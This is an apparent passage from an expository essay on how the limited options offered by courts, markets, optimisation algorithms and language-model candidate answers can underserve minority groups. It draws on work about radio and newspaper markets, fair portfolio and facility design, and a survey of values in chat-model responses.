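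Young drew attention to decision-making power, the division of labour and culture. At least the first two affect a parent who misses court for lack of childcare, because other people set the time of the hearing and the parent does the unpaid work of looking after the child. Young also warned against treating power as a good that people own more or less of, so she would probably not have been satisfied with Kasy and Abebe's weights. But she offered no procedure for deciding which options a court should add. Her argument supports giving defendants a say, but doesn't establish what they would ask for.

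### The case for working with the options at hand

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, anticipated part of this criticism. They point out that using an algorithm does not rule out other policies. A court could offer social services to the people it releases, or replace detention with supervision outside jail.

Their own model shows how this could work. In it, the court detains a defendant when the probability of a violent crime exceeds c, the average number of crimes a detention must prevent to be worthwhile. With c = 0.3, the court detains everyone whose risk is above 30%. Suppose the court could also order supervision, which prevents half of the crimes and is worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.05 crimes per defendant. For a defendant with risk p, detention is then worth p − 0.3, supervision 0.5p − 0.05 and release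 0. The best policy is to detain only people with a risk above 50% and to supervise those between 10% and 50%.

People between 30% and 50% now stay out of jail. But those between 10% and 30%, whom the court would previously have released without conditions, now have to accept supervision. So the same mathematics can handle a longer list of options, but adding options does not help everybody. The original threshold was optimal only for a court with two options.

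Adding a new option can make an existing risk tool less accurate. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that developers trained many risk tools on records from before courts sent reminders. These tools may overestimate the risk that people who now get reminders will miss court. A court that adds reminders but keeps the old risk scores could still detain people who would have turned up.

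The people who build a model often have no authority over the options. A company that sells risk scores can't fund childcare at the courthouse, and a judge may be unable to provide it unless the county pays or the law requires it. Asking the company to solve the problem could let the county avoid responsibility. Developers can, however, record which options they assumed and tell the court when the best one available still looks bad for a group.

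It also matters who gets the poor options in the meantime. If a court will jail 100 people next month whatever researchers say about detention, it would be worse to choose them with a tool that makes more mistakes about Black defendants. Narayanan, who is sceptical of the field, credits it with real corrections, such as British police changing a tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He notes that it is hard to test whether such repairs delay deeper reform, as critics sometimes claim.

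Critics of the field have given practitioners fewer tools than its supporters have. Mitchell and colleagues devote one paragraph to the decision space, and Young and Narayanan mostly explain what other people have neglected. The causal methods, the welfare weights, the loan model and the randomised trials can evaluate an option only after somebody has proposed it. Popular beliefs can keep an option from being proposed. In experiments by Fishbane and colleagues, members of the public were more likely than criminal justice professionals to assume that people who miss court do so on purpose. That belief made them less supportive of reminders and more supportive of punishment.

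## Why the available outcomes tend to suit the majority

A mistaken belief about why people miss court can keep a useful option off a court's list. But an option that a minority needs may be missing even when nobody misjudges or dislikes that minority. Economists have studied how this happens in markets, where preference minorities (groups whose tastes or needs differ from those of most customers) often find few products that suit them.

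The available outcomes tend to suit the majority because of fixed costs, which a producer has to pay however many people use the product. A radio station spends as much on a programme that reaches 1,000 listeners as on one that reaches 100,000. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, gives the example of somebody in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food. A restaurant needs a minimum number of customers to survive, so this person will find an Afghan restaurant only if enough other people in Fargo want Afghan food too.

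### Four products for the majority, one for the minority

*Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) works through an example with a majority of 1,000 people and a minority of 500. Each group buys only the products aimed at it. The first product for a group attracts a quarter of its members, the second attracts another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Every product has a fixed cost of 100 and no other costs. Each buyer pays 1, and the products for a group share that group's buyers equally.

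| Products for the group | Majority buyers | Revenue per majority product | Minority buyers | Revenue per minority product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 375 | 187.5 | 187.5 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 437.5 | 145.8 | 218.8 | 72.9 |
| 4 | 468.8 | 117.2 | 234.4 | 58.6 |
| 5 | 484.4 | 96.9 | 242.2 | 48.4 |

In the example, firms keep adding products as long as each one earns at least 100, regardless of which group its customers belong to. The majority gets four products, because a fifth would bring the revenue of each down to 96.9. The minority gets one, because two would earn only 93.8 each. The majority has twice as many people but four times as many products, and 47% of its members find something to buy, compared with 25% of the minority.

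### Why fewer options can be fair, and why these are too few

It may be reasonable for a smaller group to have fewer options, because a second product for the minority costs as much as a second one for the majority but serves half as many additional people. Berry and colleagues accept this, so they ask what a planner who valued everyone equally would have done with the same money, rather than treating the number of products as evidence of bias.

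The market's five products cost 500 in total and serve 468.75 majority members and 125 minority members, or 593.75 people in all. If the planner replaced the majority's fourth product with a second one for the minority, about 31 majority members would stop buying and 62.5 minority members would start. The total would rise to 625, the most that five products can serve. The minority would still have fewer products than the majority, two against three.

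The market doesn't produce this improvement because a firm's revenue depends on all its customers, including those it takes from other firms. The majority's fourth product has about 117 buyers, enough to cover its costs, but only about 31 of them are new. The other 86 would otherwise have bought one of the majority's other three products. A second minority product would have 94 buyers, too few to cover its costs, even though 62.5 of them would be new.

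A planner who deliberately chose the market's five products would have to value serving 31 majority members more than serving 62.5 minority members, and so value each majority member at least twice as highly as each minority member. A group's implicit welfare weight is the value that a choice implies for serving one more of its members. Kasy and Abebe use similar reasoning to infer whose interests a decision-maker puts first. A market has no such decision-maker, so the weights describe the result rather than anyone's motives.

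In an appendix, Berry and colleagues prove that the weights favour the group with more variety if each group buys only its own products, both groups have the same taste for variety, and prices are equal. Higher prices for the minority's products can reverse the result. If minority members paid 1.10 each in the example, two products would earn 103 apiece and both would stay on the market. If they paid 0.75, even a single product would earn only 94, and the minority would have no products.

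### Evidence from radio

Radio is a good test of this theory because almost all of a station's costs are fixed, its signal covers a limited area, and black and white Americans mostly listen to different stations. In 2005, stations with an "urban" format accounted for 55% of black listening and 4% of white listening.

Waldfogel compared 246 US radio markets in 1997. The average market had 24.5 commercial stations, of which 1.9 targeted black listeners and 1.1 targeted Hispanic listeners. Markets with 100,000 more black residents had about 0.7 more black-targeted stations, and the share of black residents listening at a given time was about 0.3 percentage points higher. The size of the white population had no measurable effect on black listening, or vice versa. Waldfogel calls the within-group effects preference externalities, meaning that people benefit from neighbours who share their tastes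 because together they make more products viable.

These are comparisons between cities, so other differences between the cities could explain part of the pattern. Waldfogel also did not try to decide whether minorities had too few stations, and he noted that fewer might be optimal. The amount of listening could not have answered that question, because Black residents listened more than white residents (17.9% against 15.4% at a given time) although far fewer stations targeted them.

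Berry and colleagues took up that question with data from 2005, covering 127 markets for black and white listeners and 83 for Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They estimated how many people in each group would start listening if a market gained one more station of either type.
2. They inferred what a station costs to run. If a market supports eight black-targeted stations but not nine, the yearly cost must lie between what each of the eight earns and what each would earn if there were nine.
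3. They calculated which welfare weights would make the existing mix of stations the best use of the money.

A dollar spent on one more minority-targeted station would have attracted nearly 40% more new listeners than a dollar spent on one more majority-targeted one. The implied weights were 2 to 3 times higher for white than for black listeners, and 1.5 to 2 times higher for non-Hispanic than for Hispanic listeners. The ranges are the same in the *Journal of Industrial Economics* version (2016).

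These ranges depend on an assumption about advertising prices. The researchers knew the average price in each market but not the price at each station. Earlier research had found that stations aimed at minorities earned about 25% less per listener, so the researchers estimated the model once with lower advertising prices for minority listeners and once with equal prices.

| Assumption | White weight divided by black weight | Non-Hispanic weight divided by Hispanic weight |
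|---|---|---|
| Advertisers pay less for minority listeners | 2.1 to 2.9 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Advertisers pay the same for everyone | 1.5 to 1.9 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

If advertisers are assumed to pay the same for minority listeners as for others, the evidence of bias against Hispanic listeners mostly disappears, and the lower estimates for black listeners are not statistically significant. Some evidence supports the assumption of lower prices, and the researchers made other choices that made bias harder to find, such as using the highest plausible cost for minority stations and the lowest for the rest. But the model takes advertising prices as given. A discount on minority audiences reduces the number of stations for them whether it reflects listeners' incomes or advertisers' prejudice, so the absence of hostility among station owners does not rule out prejudice among advertisers.

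The difference between the two minorities comes from who listens to whose stations. About half of Hispanic listening goes to stations aimed at other people, compared with a quarter of black listening, so Hispanic listeners gain more when the majority gets another station. White listeners also make up part of the audience for black-targeted stations, while hardly any non-Hispanic people listen to Spanish-language ones. If the majority also enjoys a minority's stations, its enjoyment helps justify them, so the same number of stations implies less concern for the minority.

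When Berry and colleagues used the Hispanic figures for this cross-listening in their calculation for black listeners, the black weight rose from about half the white weight to about 1.3 times that weight. Fixed costs therefore do not always produce a bias against the smaller group. The bias is most likely when neither group places much value on what the other likes.

### When one group's growth makes things worse for another

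In the cases so far, a larger majority does little for the minority but does not clearly harm it. Waldfogel gives a small example of how harm can arise. A fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people will buy only apples, and five others prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so the town has one apple seller. Then five people arrive who will buy only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, the apple seller is left with five and closes, and the apple lovers have nothing to buy.

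A product can also stay on the market but change to suit other people. Most American cities in the 1990s had only one or two daily newspapers, so a newspaper's content mattered more to readers than the number of papers. In *Who Affects Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?*, George and Waldfogel (2003) analyzed sales in 269 metropolitan areas and found that black and white residents were each more likely to buy a daily paper where their own group was larger. Black residents were less likely to buy one where the white population was larger, but the size of the black population had no clear effect on white residents' purchases.

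As a city's white population grows, its only newspaper can shift away from what black readers want, because black and white readers tend to prefer different coverage. In Chicago, the *Tribune* had an estimated 62% of the two main papers' sales among white readers but only 17% among black readers. The papers that black readers preferred assigned more of their staff to entertainment and lifestyle, and newspapers generally put more staff on such "soft" news in cities where black residents made up a larger share of the population.

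The sales records did not include buyers' race, so George and Waldfogel inferred it from the racial make-up of each postal district. They found similar results for Hispanic and non-Hispanic readers, but not for groups defined by education, income or age. A difference between groups is evidently not enough to produce the effect.

The same conditions exist in other markets. Waldfogel's *Who Benefits Whom in the Neighborhood?* reports that the products available in local shops depend on the mix of people who live nearby as well as on their number. The problem is more serious for drugs, because sales of a treatment for a rare disease may never cover the cost of developing it.

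### What happens when products become cheap

If fixed costs cause the problem, lowering them should help. Suppose the fixed cost of a product in the first example fell from 100 to 50. The majority would then get nine products and the minority four. About 50% of the majority and 47% of the minority would find something to buy, so the gap would shrink from 22 percentage points to three.

The implicit welfare weights, however, would become more unequal. The majority's ninth product would attract only one new buyer, while a fifth product for the minority would attract about eight, so the implicit weight on a majority member would be at least eight times that on a minority member. The weights measure how badly the last bit of money is spent, which is different from how the minority fares overall. When nearly everyone has a suitable product, an extreme ratio may concern only a handful of people.

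The internet can also help by combining demand from people who live far apart. Waldfogel predicted in 1999 that satellite and internet radio would let someone in Fargo benefit from people with the same taste across the country. Choi and Bell, in *Preference Minorities and the Internet*, found evidence of this in sales by Diapers.com, an online shop for baby products. Local shops have limited shelf space and stock what most of their customers want. Among places with the same number of potential customers, online sales were more than 50% higher where those customers were a local minority.

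Yet the size of a person's group still mattered for online news. In *Social Networks and the Demand for News*, an early draft of a 2019 journal article, George and Peukert (2013) studied the web visits of 39,102 black and white households in 322 metropolitan areas. A black household was 6 percentage points more likely to visit a news site in a given month for each additional million black residents in its area, and 1.6 points less likely for each additional million white residents.

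Black households in areas with larger black populations also visited more non-local news sites. Fixed costs can't explain this, because a national site is equally available everywhere. George and Peukert suggest that people in larger groups have richer social networks, which give them more reasons to follow the news. They found that black households used social media more where the black population was larger, and that accounting for this use weakened the link between population size and news reading. This evidence is indirect, since they could not observe the networks. If they are right, adding products for a small group will not give its members everything a larger group enjoys.

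Generative AI has lowered the cost of some products much further. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, estimate that the number of new e-books appearing on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. Their detection software found AI-written text in more than half of the books released in 2025. Most of these books had very few readers, and in the study's demand model, they increased the total benefit to readers by about 7% that year. This is small compared with the growth in titles, but it is an average over all readers. The study does not break down the result by group, so people with rare tastes might have gained much more than 7% or nothing at all.

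AI can also affect what human creators offer. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a website for illustrators, in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* Artists who drew characters from series that attracted many AI images, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most. Artists more exposed to AI also began to draw characters from a wider range of series. This might benefit fans of neglected series, unless the fall in uploads outweighs it.

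*Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026) explains that a seller may not offer more varieties even when they cost little, because each new variety takes sales from the existing ones. In a classic model where buyers differ in only one respect, a seller earns the most by offering a single variety. When products or buyers differ in several respects, the most profitable menu usually has infinitely many varieties if adding them costs nothing. But some of these may be deliberately inferior versions for people who will pay less, so a longer menu can leave a poorer minority with a worse product than the seller could have made.

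### From markets to algorithms

Of the algorithmic systems discussed so far, the job site that uses one set of ranking weights for everyone is most like a city with one newspaper. If the site maximises average value, an influx of majority users can make its recommendations worse for the minority, just as an influx of majority readers can make the newspaper worse for minority readers.

A newspaper can't afford to print a different edition for every reader, but a website can vary its rankings at little cost. The platforms' worry about discrimination is therefore a better explanation than fixed costs for why they use the same weights for everyone. When a language model writes the options, a low cost per answer doesn't ensure variety either, because the model can give many people much the same answer.

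For many other decisions, the main expense is staff, space or other things software can't provide. AI can write an advertisement for a part-time developer job in seconds, but an employer still has to divide up the work and hire a second person. A court can send text reminders cheaply, but it needs a room and staff to offer childcare. Cheaper software could even make an outcome space more lopsided if it adds many options for people who need only information and none for people who need a service.

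In a market, people can also choose among the products on offer, so a new Spanish-language station helps its audience as soon as they tune in. But a defendant benefits from a new alternative to jail only if the judge uses it.

Finally, a public body doesn't have to recover its costs from the people it serves, so a fixed cost that fully explains why a market lacks an option may be a weak reason for a public programme to lack it too. In the earlier example, a part-time course would cost an extra $60,000 a year and raise the 20 parents' combined earnings by $120,000. If the parents could pay only $2,000 each, a private school could collect only $40,000 and wouldn't open the course, but the city could justify paying the remaining $20,000.

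## Choosing a limited set of outcomes that serves every group

A city willing to pay for a part-time course still can't design a separate course for every resident. Fixed costs limit it to a few courses, and the fairness rules discussed so far apply only after it has chosen them. A smaller group of researchers studies how to choose a few options from a large range so that every group has a suitable one.

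### A few investment products for many customers

Diana, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and Learning for Fair Portfolio Design*, consider an investment firm with a large number of customers. Each portfolio costs money to run, so the firm offers only a few. Each customer has a risk tolerance τ, which is the largest standard deviation of returns they will accept, and the firm never puts them in a riskier portfolio than that. Since higher risk allows higher expected returns, a customer whose tolerance lies between two products has to take the safer one and loses some return. This loss is the customer's regret:

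R_τ(c) = r(τ) − max r(cⱼ), taken over the products with cⱼ ≤ τ.

Here r(τ) is the best expected return from a portfolio made for that customer, and c = (c₁, …, c_p) lists the risk levels of the p products on offer. Customers can always hold cash, which earns nothing, so nobody's regret is larger than r(τ).

A group's regret is the average regret of its members. The firm could minimise the average over all customers, or it could minimise the regret of the worst-served group:

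min over c of [ max over groups k of R_k(c) ].

Diana and colleagues prefer this second objective, minimax group regret, to requiring equal regret for every group. Equal regret may be impossible, and where it is possible, no group has higher regret under the minimax solution than it would under equality.

Suppose a firm can offer only one portfolio to 100 customers, who each invest $10,000. Ten are cautious and could earn $400 a year each from a portfolio made for them, while the other 90 are bold and could earn $600 each from one made for them.

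| Product | Regret of each cautious customer | Regret of each bold customer | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $0 | $200 | $180 |
| Risky | $400 | $0 | $40 |

A firm that minimises average regret offers the risky product, and the ten cautious customers hold cash. If the firm instead minimises the regret of the worst-served group, it offers the cautious product, which reduces the largest group loss from $400 to $200 per customer. But this costs the bold customers $18,000 in total and gains the cautious ones only $4,000. Offering a second product would remove the conflict here. Diana and colleagues use a similar example to prove that optimising either objective can give arbitrarily bad results when measured by the other.

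The group objective doesn't always favour the minority. If a cautious portfolio earned only $100, offering it would cost each bold customer $500, while offering the risky product would cost each cautious customer $100. Both objectives would then select the risky product, although the cautious customers would lose everything they could have earned, because the formula measures losses in dollars rather than as a share of potential earnings. This could matter because wealthier people generally tolerate more risk, so the group with the larger dollar losses may also be the richest.

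### How the algorithm finds the products

The firm only needs to consider products whose risk exactly matches some customer's tolerance. It can raise any other product's risk to the next higher customer tolerance, and everyone who could already use the product still can, with the same or a higher return. Even so, there are about 2.1 million possible sets of five products for 50 customers.

To minimise average regret, the algorithm orders the customers from most cautious to boldest and considers where to place the riskiest product. If that product matches customer 40's tolerance, customers 40 to 50 take it, and the firm still has to choose four products for customers 1 to 39, which is a smaller version of the same problem. The algorithm solves each smaller version once, stores the answers in a table and uses them to solve the larger versions, a technique called dynamic programming. For n customers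 and p products, the running time grows in proportion to n²p, which is 12,500 here.

For the group objective, Diana and colleagues set up a game between a designer and an adversary:

1. The adversary gives each group a weight, starting with equal weights.
2. The designer uses the dynamic program to find the products with the lowest weighted regret.
3. The adversary moves weight towards the groups that did worst, and the game returns to step 2.

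In the example with $400 and $600, the designer first picks the cautious product because its weighted regret is $100, compared with $200 for the risky one. The adversary then moves weight to the bold customers. Once the bold customers have more than two-thirds of the weight, the designer switches to the risky product, and the adversary starts to move weight back. Over many rounds, the designer picks the cautious product about two-thirds of the time.

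The output is a lottery that gives each round's product set the same probability. After T rounds with g groups, the worst-served group's expected regret is above the lowest possible value by at most

B(√(2 ln g / T) + ln g / T),

where B is the highest return any customer could get. For three groups and 500 rounds, that is about 7% of B.

### A guarantee on average and a guarantee on the actual set

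In the example, the lottery gives each group an expected regret of about $133, lower than the $200 that the best single product can guarantee. But if the firm draws once and keeps the result, the cautious customers have a one-in-three chance of holding cash and losing $400 every year. Diana and colleagues recommend the average guarantee for firms that can offer different products at different times. It would do little to help people who live with a single draw for decades, as they would with the site of a hospital.

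The gap between the lottery's guarantee and that of a fixed set can grow in proportion to the number of groups. But a firm that multiplies its number of products by the number of groups can always match the lottery's guarantee with a fixed set, because it can include the best products for each group. For example, a firm that serves two groups with one product would instead offer two, the best one for each group.

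Diana and colleagues also give a method for directly finding a nearly optimal fixed set. It tracks the possible combinations of the groups' regrets, rounded to a chosen precision. With 101 possible values per group, there are about 10,000 combinations for two groups but 10 billion for five. If the groups are separate ranges of risk tolerance, a faster method works even for many groups.

The researchers tested the algorithms on the returns of 50 US stocks from 2005 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they drew 50 simulated customers from three groups with overlapping risk tolerances and aimed for five products. Taking every product that appeared during 500 rounds of the game gave very low regret, but required between 8 and 19 products, with a median of 13. The researchers then shortened this list by repeatedly removing the riskier of the two most similar products. With only five products left,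 this did worse than the other methods. With seven, two more than the target, it did at least as well on group regret as an exact method restricted to five, and took about 0.3 seconds instead of 14.

### An option close to everyone

The algorithm can put investors in order because they differ in only one number in this model, whereas people who need a hospital differ in where they live. In *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019) ask how a county should place k hospitals for n residents. They reject the common aim of minimising the longest journey, because a few remote residents could then determine where the hospitals go.

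In one example, three facilities serve six people on a road. Two people live at mile 0, two at mile 1, and one at each end of the road, say 100 miles away. The usual methods, including those that minimise average distance, give each remote resident a facility and make the four people in the middle share one.

Jung and colleagues instead calculate a neighbourhood radius for each person, the distance they must go to find n/k people, including themselves. Here n/k is 2. Each person in the middle has a neighbour at the same address, so their radius is zero, and both mile 0 and mile 1 need a facility. A remote resident's radius is about 100 miles, so a journey of that length counts as fair.

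They prove that k facilities can always be placed so that everyone has one within twice their own radius. The algorithm places the first facility at the home of the person with the smallest radius. It then sets aside everyone whose distance from that home is no more than the sum of the two people's radii, and repeats the process with those who remain. The circles around the chosen homes never overlap and each contains at least n/k people, so k facilities are enough. Anyone set aside has a radius at least as large as that of the person at the facility, so they travel at most twice their own radius. On address data from two US counties, a refined version came closer to this ideal than standard methods and spread people more evenly across the facilities.

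The same idea applies to products if distance measures how far a product is from what a person wants. People with rare tastes then have a large radius, so the nearest product can be a poor match for them and still meet the guarantee.

### An option for every large enough group

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) proposes a guarantee for groups instead of individuals. A choice of k options for n people is proportionally fair if no group of n/k people has an alternative that is closer to every member than any of the chosen options. Suppose a planner can build three parks for two dense urban neighbourhoods and a sprawling suburb, each with a third of the population. Minimising total distance can put two parks in the suburb and leave the urban neighbourhoods to share the third. Under proportional fairness, each area gets one.

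Nobody has to name the groups in advance, because the guarantee covers every large enough set of people. If one of the neighbourhoods is home mainly to a racial minority, its residents get a park even if the planner has no data on race.

Sometimes every possible choice leaves some group with a valid objection. Chen and colleagues therefore let a group object only if the new option would be more than ρ times closer to each member. Their algorithm expands circles around all the possible sites at the same speed and opens a site when its circle contains n/k people whom no open site has reached. This guarantees ρ = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. They also showed that no method can guarantee a ρ below 2.

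That gap remained for seven years. In June 2026, Cookson, Deltl and Oh used a computer search in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* to show that no method can guarantee a factor below 2.1508 in general. Their August paper, *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (2026), proves that a factor of 2 is always achievable if every person's own location is a possible site. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6-Sol generated the proof. It failed at first, then solved the case of a single option, and found the full proof when the researchers gave it that solution to build on. The result also lowers the size a group needs to object, from n/k people to anything above n/(k + 1). With 100 people and four options, 21 people can object instead of 25. No fast algorithm is known for finding such a set.

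For products, the condition in the August result means that the firm could make exactly what each person wants. If it can't, the factor of 2 is sometimes impossible to achieve, so a restricted range of possible products can weaken the guarantee no matter how the firm chooses from it.

Groups below the threshold have no such protection. If there are two options for two clusters with 60% and 40% of the people, Chen and colleagues' algorithm may put both in the larger cluster, because a group needs 50% of the people to object. They suggest choosing a set that satisfies the guarantee and has a low total distance, which would normally give each cluster an option. The rule also doesn't tie the number of options a group gets to its size. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) points out that it can allow one option for a big cluster and ten for a small one, and proposes a stricter condition.

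In *Fair Transit Stop Placement*, Aziz, Gai and colleagues (2026) defend proportionality against rules that put the worst-off first, because a planner who concentrates on one isolated resident may end up with bus stops that are convenient for nobody. They also consider options that are useful only in combination, such as a stop near a passenger's home and another near work. An algorithm that picks stops one at a time, as if each endpoint were a separate person, cannot guarantee a factor below 3 for groups large enough to claim a pair. Their algorithm evaluates pairs and achieves a factor of 2.41, but it gives no guarantee to larger groups that would need more than two stops. The city's parents also need a combination, because a part-time course may be useless to them without childcare.

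### When everyone has to share one outcome

Sometimes a town can choose only one outcome for everybody, so nobody can envy another person's. Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, in *Harm Ratio*, propose a replacement for envy. Person i has a complaint against outcome o if some other outcome o′ would more than double i's utility while making at most one other person worse off. The individual harm ratio is at most α if, for every such alternative,

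½ · uᵢ(o′) ≤ α · uᵢ(o).

The factor of ½ comes from dividing goods between two people, where someone with a fair half could double their share by taking the other half.

In one of their examples, three people must choose between two outcomes, say a sports hall and a library. The hall is worth 1 to each of the first two people and 0 to the third. The library is worth 0.1 to each of the first two and 1 to the third. Although the third person gets nothing from the hall, the hall has a good individual harm ratio because switching to the library would hurt the other two.

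Ebadian and colleagues therefore add a group version, in which a group S may complain even if its preferred outcome hurts another group T of any size. The more people that outcome would hurt, the more S must gain from it, because the rule multiplies its value to S by S's share of the two groups combined. For the third person, the library counts as ⅓ × 1 = 0.33. This is more than the 0 they get from the hall, so the hall fails. The other two get 0.1 from the library, while the hall counts as ⅔ × 1 = 0.67 for them, so the library fails too.

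If outcomes can be mixed, for instance by lottery or by sharing time, some mixture always passes. Ebadian and colleagues prove that the mixture with the highest product of everyone's utilities has a group harm ratio of at most 1. In this example, that mixture would make the building a sports hall about 63% of the time, which is worth 0.67 to each of the first two people and 0.37 to the third.

Real decisions often don't allow mixtures. In 321 votes on public projects in five Polish cities, the group harm ratio was high for small groups under all five voting rules the researchers tested, and fell steadily as they restricted the measure to larger groups. They suggest that an election organiser might accept unfairness to small groups in a large election. This is reasonable if the unfairness affects one resident who dislikes every winning project, but less reasonable if it affects a minority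 that loses every year.

### What a small minority can expect

Suppose 100 people share four options, and ten of them want something that the other 90 don't. The table compares what the standards guarantee those ten people. The last row covers the case where everyone shares a single outcome.

| Standard | Must someone name the group? | Guarantee for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax group regret | Yes | Their average regret counts as much as that of the 90 |
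| Fair facility location | No | An option at most twice as far away as the nearest 25 people extend |
| Proportionally fair clustering | No | No option of their own, because they are fewer than 25 |
| Group harm ratio of 1 | No | At least 10% of the most they could get, if they all want the same thing |

Only minimax group regret gives a small group the same weight as a large one, and only if someone has identified the small group. The other objectives also protect groups that nobody has identified, but the protection weakens as the group gets smaller or disappears below a certain group size.

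A low average regret for a group doesn't protect everyone in it. If two of the city's 20 parents work at night and lose 0.9 each because they can't attend any course, while the rest lose nothing, the group's average regret is 0.09. The city could define smaller groups, but if it treated each person as a group, a single resident with unusual needs could determine what everyone else gets. Smaller groups also require more data. In Diana and colleagues' guarantee, the sample needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population, so it is about ten times as large when that share is 1% as when it is 10%.

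### Measuring regret and describing the possible options

Regret is only as meaningful as the ideal outcome it is measured against. In Diana and colleagues' experiments, the ideal portfolio for customers with the highest risk tolerance consists entirely of Netflix shares, because Netflix had the highest return of the 50 stocks over the period studied. These customers' regret is partly the loss of a return that nobody could have counted on in advance. The benefit of an untried course is even harder to estimate.

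A good set of options also has to reach the right people. The part-time course, for example, does not help a parent who never hears about it. Diana and colleagues assume that the firm knows each customer's tolerance and assigns the best suitable product. Recent work on automated systems that can switch between a few policies in uncertain environments makes a similar assumption. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that choosing the best k policies is equivalent to dividing the possible environments into k sets and finding the best policy for each. But *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that its guarantee does not account for any loss from having to find out which policy fits.

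The most serious limitation is that somebody must first describe the range of options. Suppose the city can run only one of its three courses: the long full-time course A, the shorter course B, or the part-time course C*. The table shows the regret for each course in units of $10,000 a year.

| Course | Regret of each majority member | Regret of each parent | Regret of each parent if nobody has thought of C* |
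|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C* | 0.9 | 0 | – |

If the city knows about C*, minimax group regret selects B. This is a poor compromise, because compared with A it raises the parents' combined earnings by $20,000 and lowers everyone else's by $320,000. If the city can afford two courses, minimax group regret selects A and C*, and nobody has any regret.

If nobody has thought of C*, the objective selects A when there is money for one course, and the parents appear to lose only 0.1. When there is money for two, it selects A and B, and everyone's calculated regret is zero, although each parent still earns $6,000 a year less than they could with C*.

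Diana and colleagues avoid this problem because they can calculate every possible portfolio of 50 stocks. Aziz and colleagues start from a list of candidate bus stops, which a planner can draw up from a map. But a city can't use a formula or a map to list every possible course.

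## When a language model writes the options

A city that can't list every possible course could ask a language model to suggest some, but the model may leave out the ones a minority needs. Developers teach chat models what people want by asking people to choose among a few answers, and a model usually writes those too.

### How a missing answer stays missing

A chat model begins as a system trained to continue text. To make it more useful, developers have a model write a few responses to a prompt, usually four at most, and ask a person which one is best. These responses are the candidate set. Further training makes the chat model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones.

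The candidate set is a small outcome space for the person choosing, and it limits what the developer can learn. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular answer. If all four candidates are secular, a religious person will still pick one, perhaps the warmest. The developer then learns something about how much that person values warmth, but doesn't learn that they wanted a religious answer, just as a platform gets no clicks on an ad that no employer has placed.

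Suppose 4% of a model's answers to this prompt mention faith. If the developer samples four answers independently, the chance that at least one mentions faith is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. If 20% of people would choose such an answer whenever they saw one, only about 3% of the recorded choices will be answers that mention faith.

### What 15,000 people chose and what 21 models wrote

Zhang and colleagues tested how far models' answers match what people want, using 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or for help with talking to one's mother. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose their favorite of four answers to each. All four answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, a model made by Meta, which also employed most of the researchers. One was the model's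 default answer, and the researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced.

For 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

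A secular-rational answer scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. The second dimension worked the same way, with 1 for self-expression and 0 for survival. A person's score was the average over the answers they chose, so someone who picked three traditional answers, one balanced and one secular-rational scored 1.5/5 = 0.3. In every country, many people fell on each side of both dimensions. The five countries looked similar, so a separate model for each country would not have solved the problem.

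The researchers then had 21 models answer the prompts freely, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged where each answer stood relative to the balanced one. In English, almost all the scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and Zhang and colleagues report that these scores matched the preferences of only 41% of people. They calculated this figure by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. For example, if the lowest scores were 0.6 and 0.55, a person with 0.7 and 0.8 would count as matched, but a person with 0.7 and 0.4 would not.

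The other 59% don't necessarily dislike what chat models write, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which a person chose the default answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four answers. The researchers excluded the default because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave those values two of the four places. Including it moves people's scores towards self-expression, so the 41% would probably rise, though a substantial share of people in each country still leaned towards survival values.

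The models' answers also varied with the language of the prompt. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, but in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. For example, one small Llama model's introduction to an essay about Wikipedia praised inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but mentioned free access and saving time in Hindi.

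### Asking for four different answers

The candidate sets are better evidence of the problem than the 41%. When a model produced four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and only 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Making word choice more random did not reliably help, because a model can phrase the same values in many ways.

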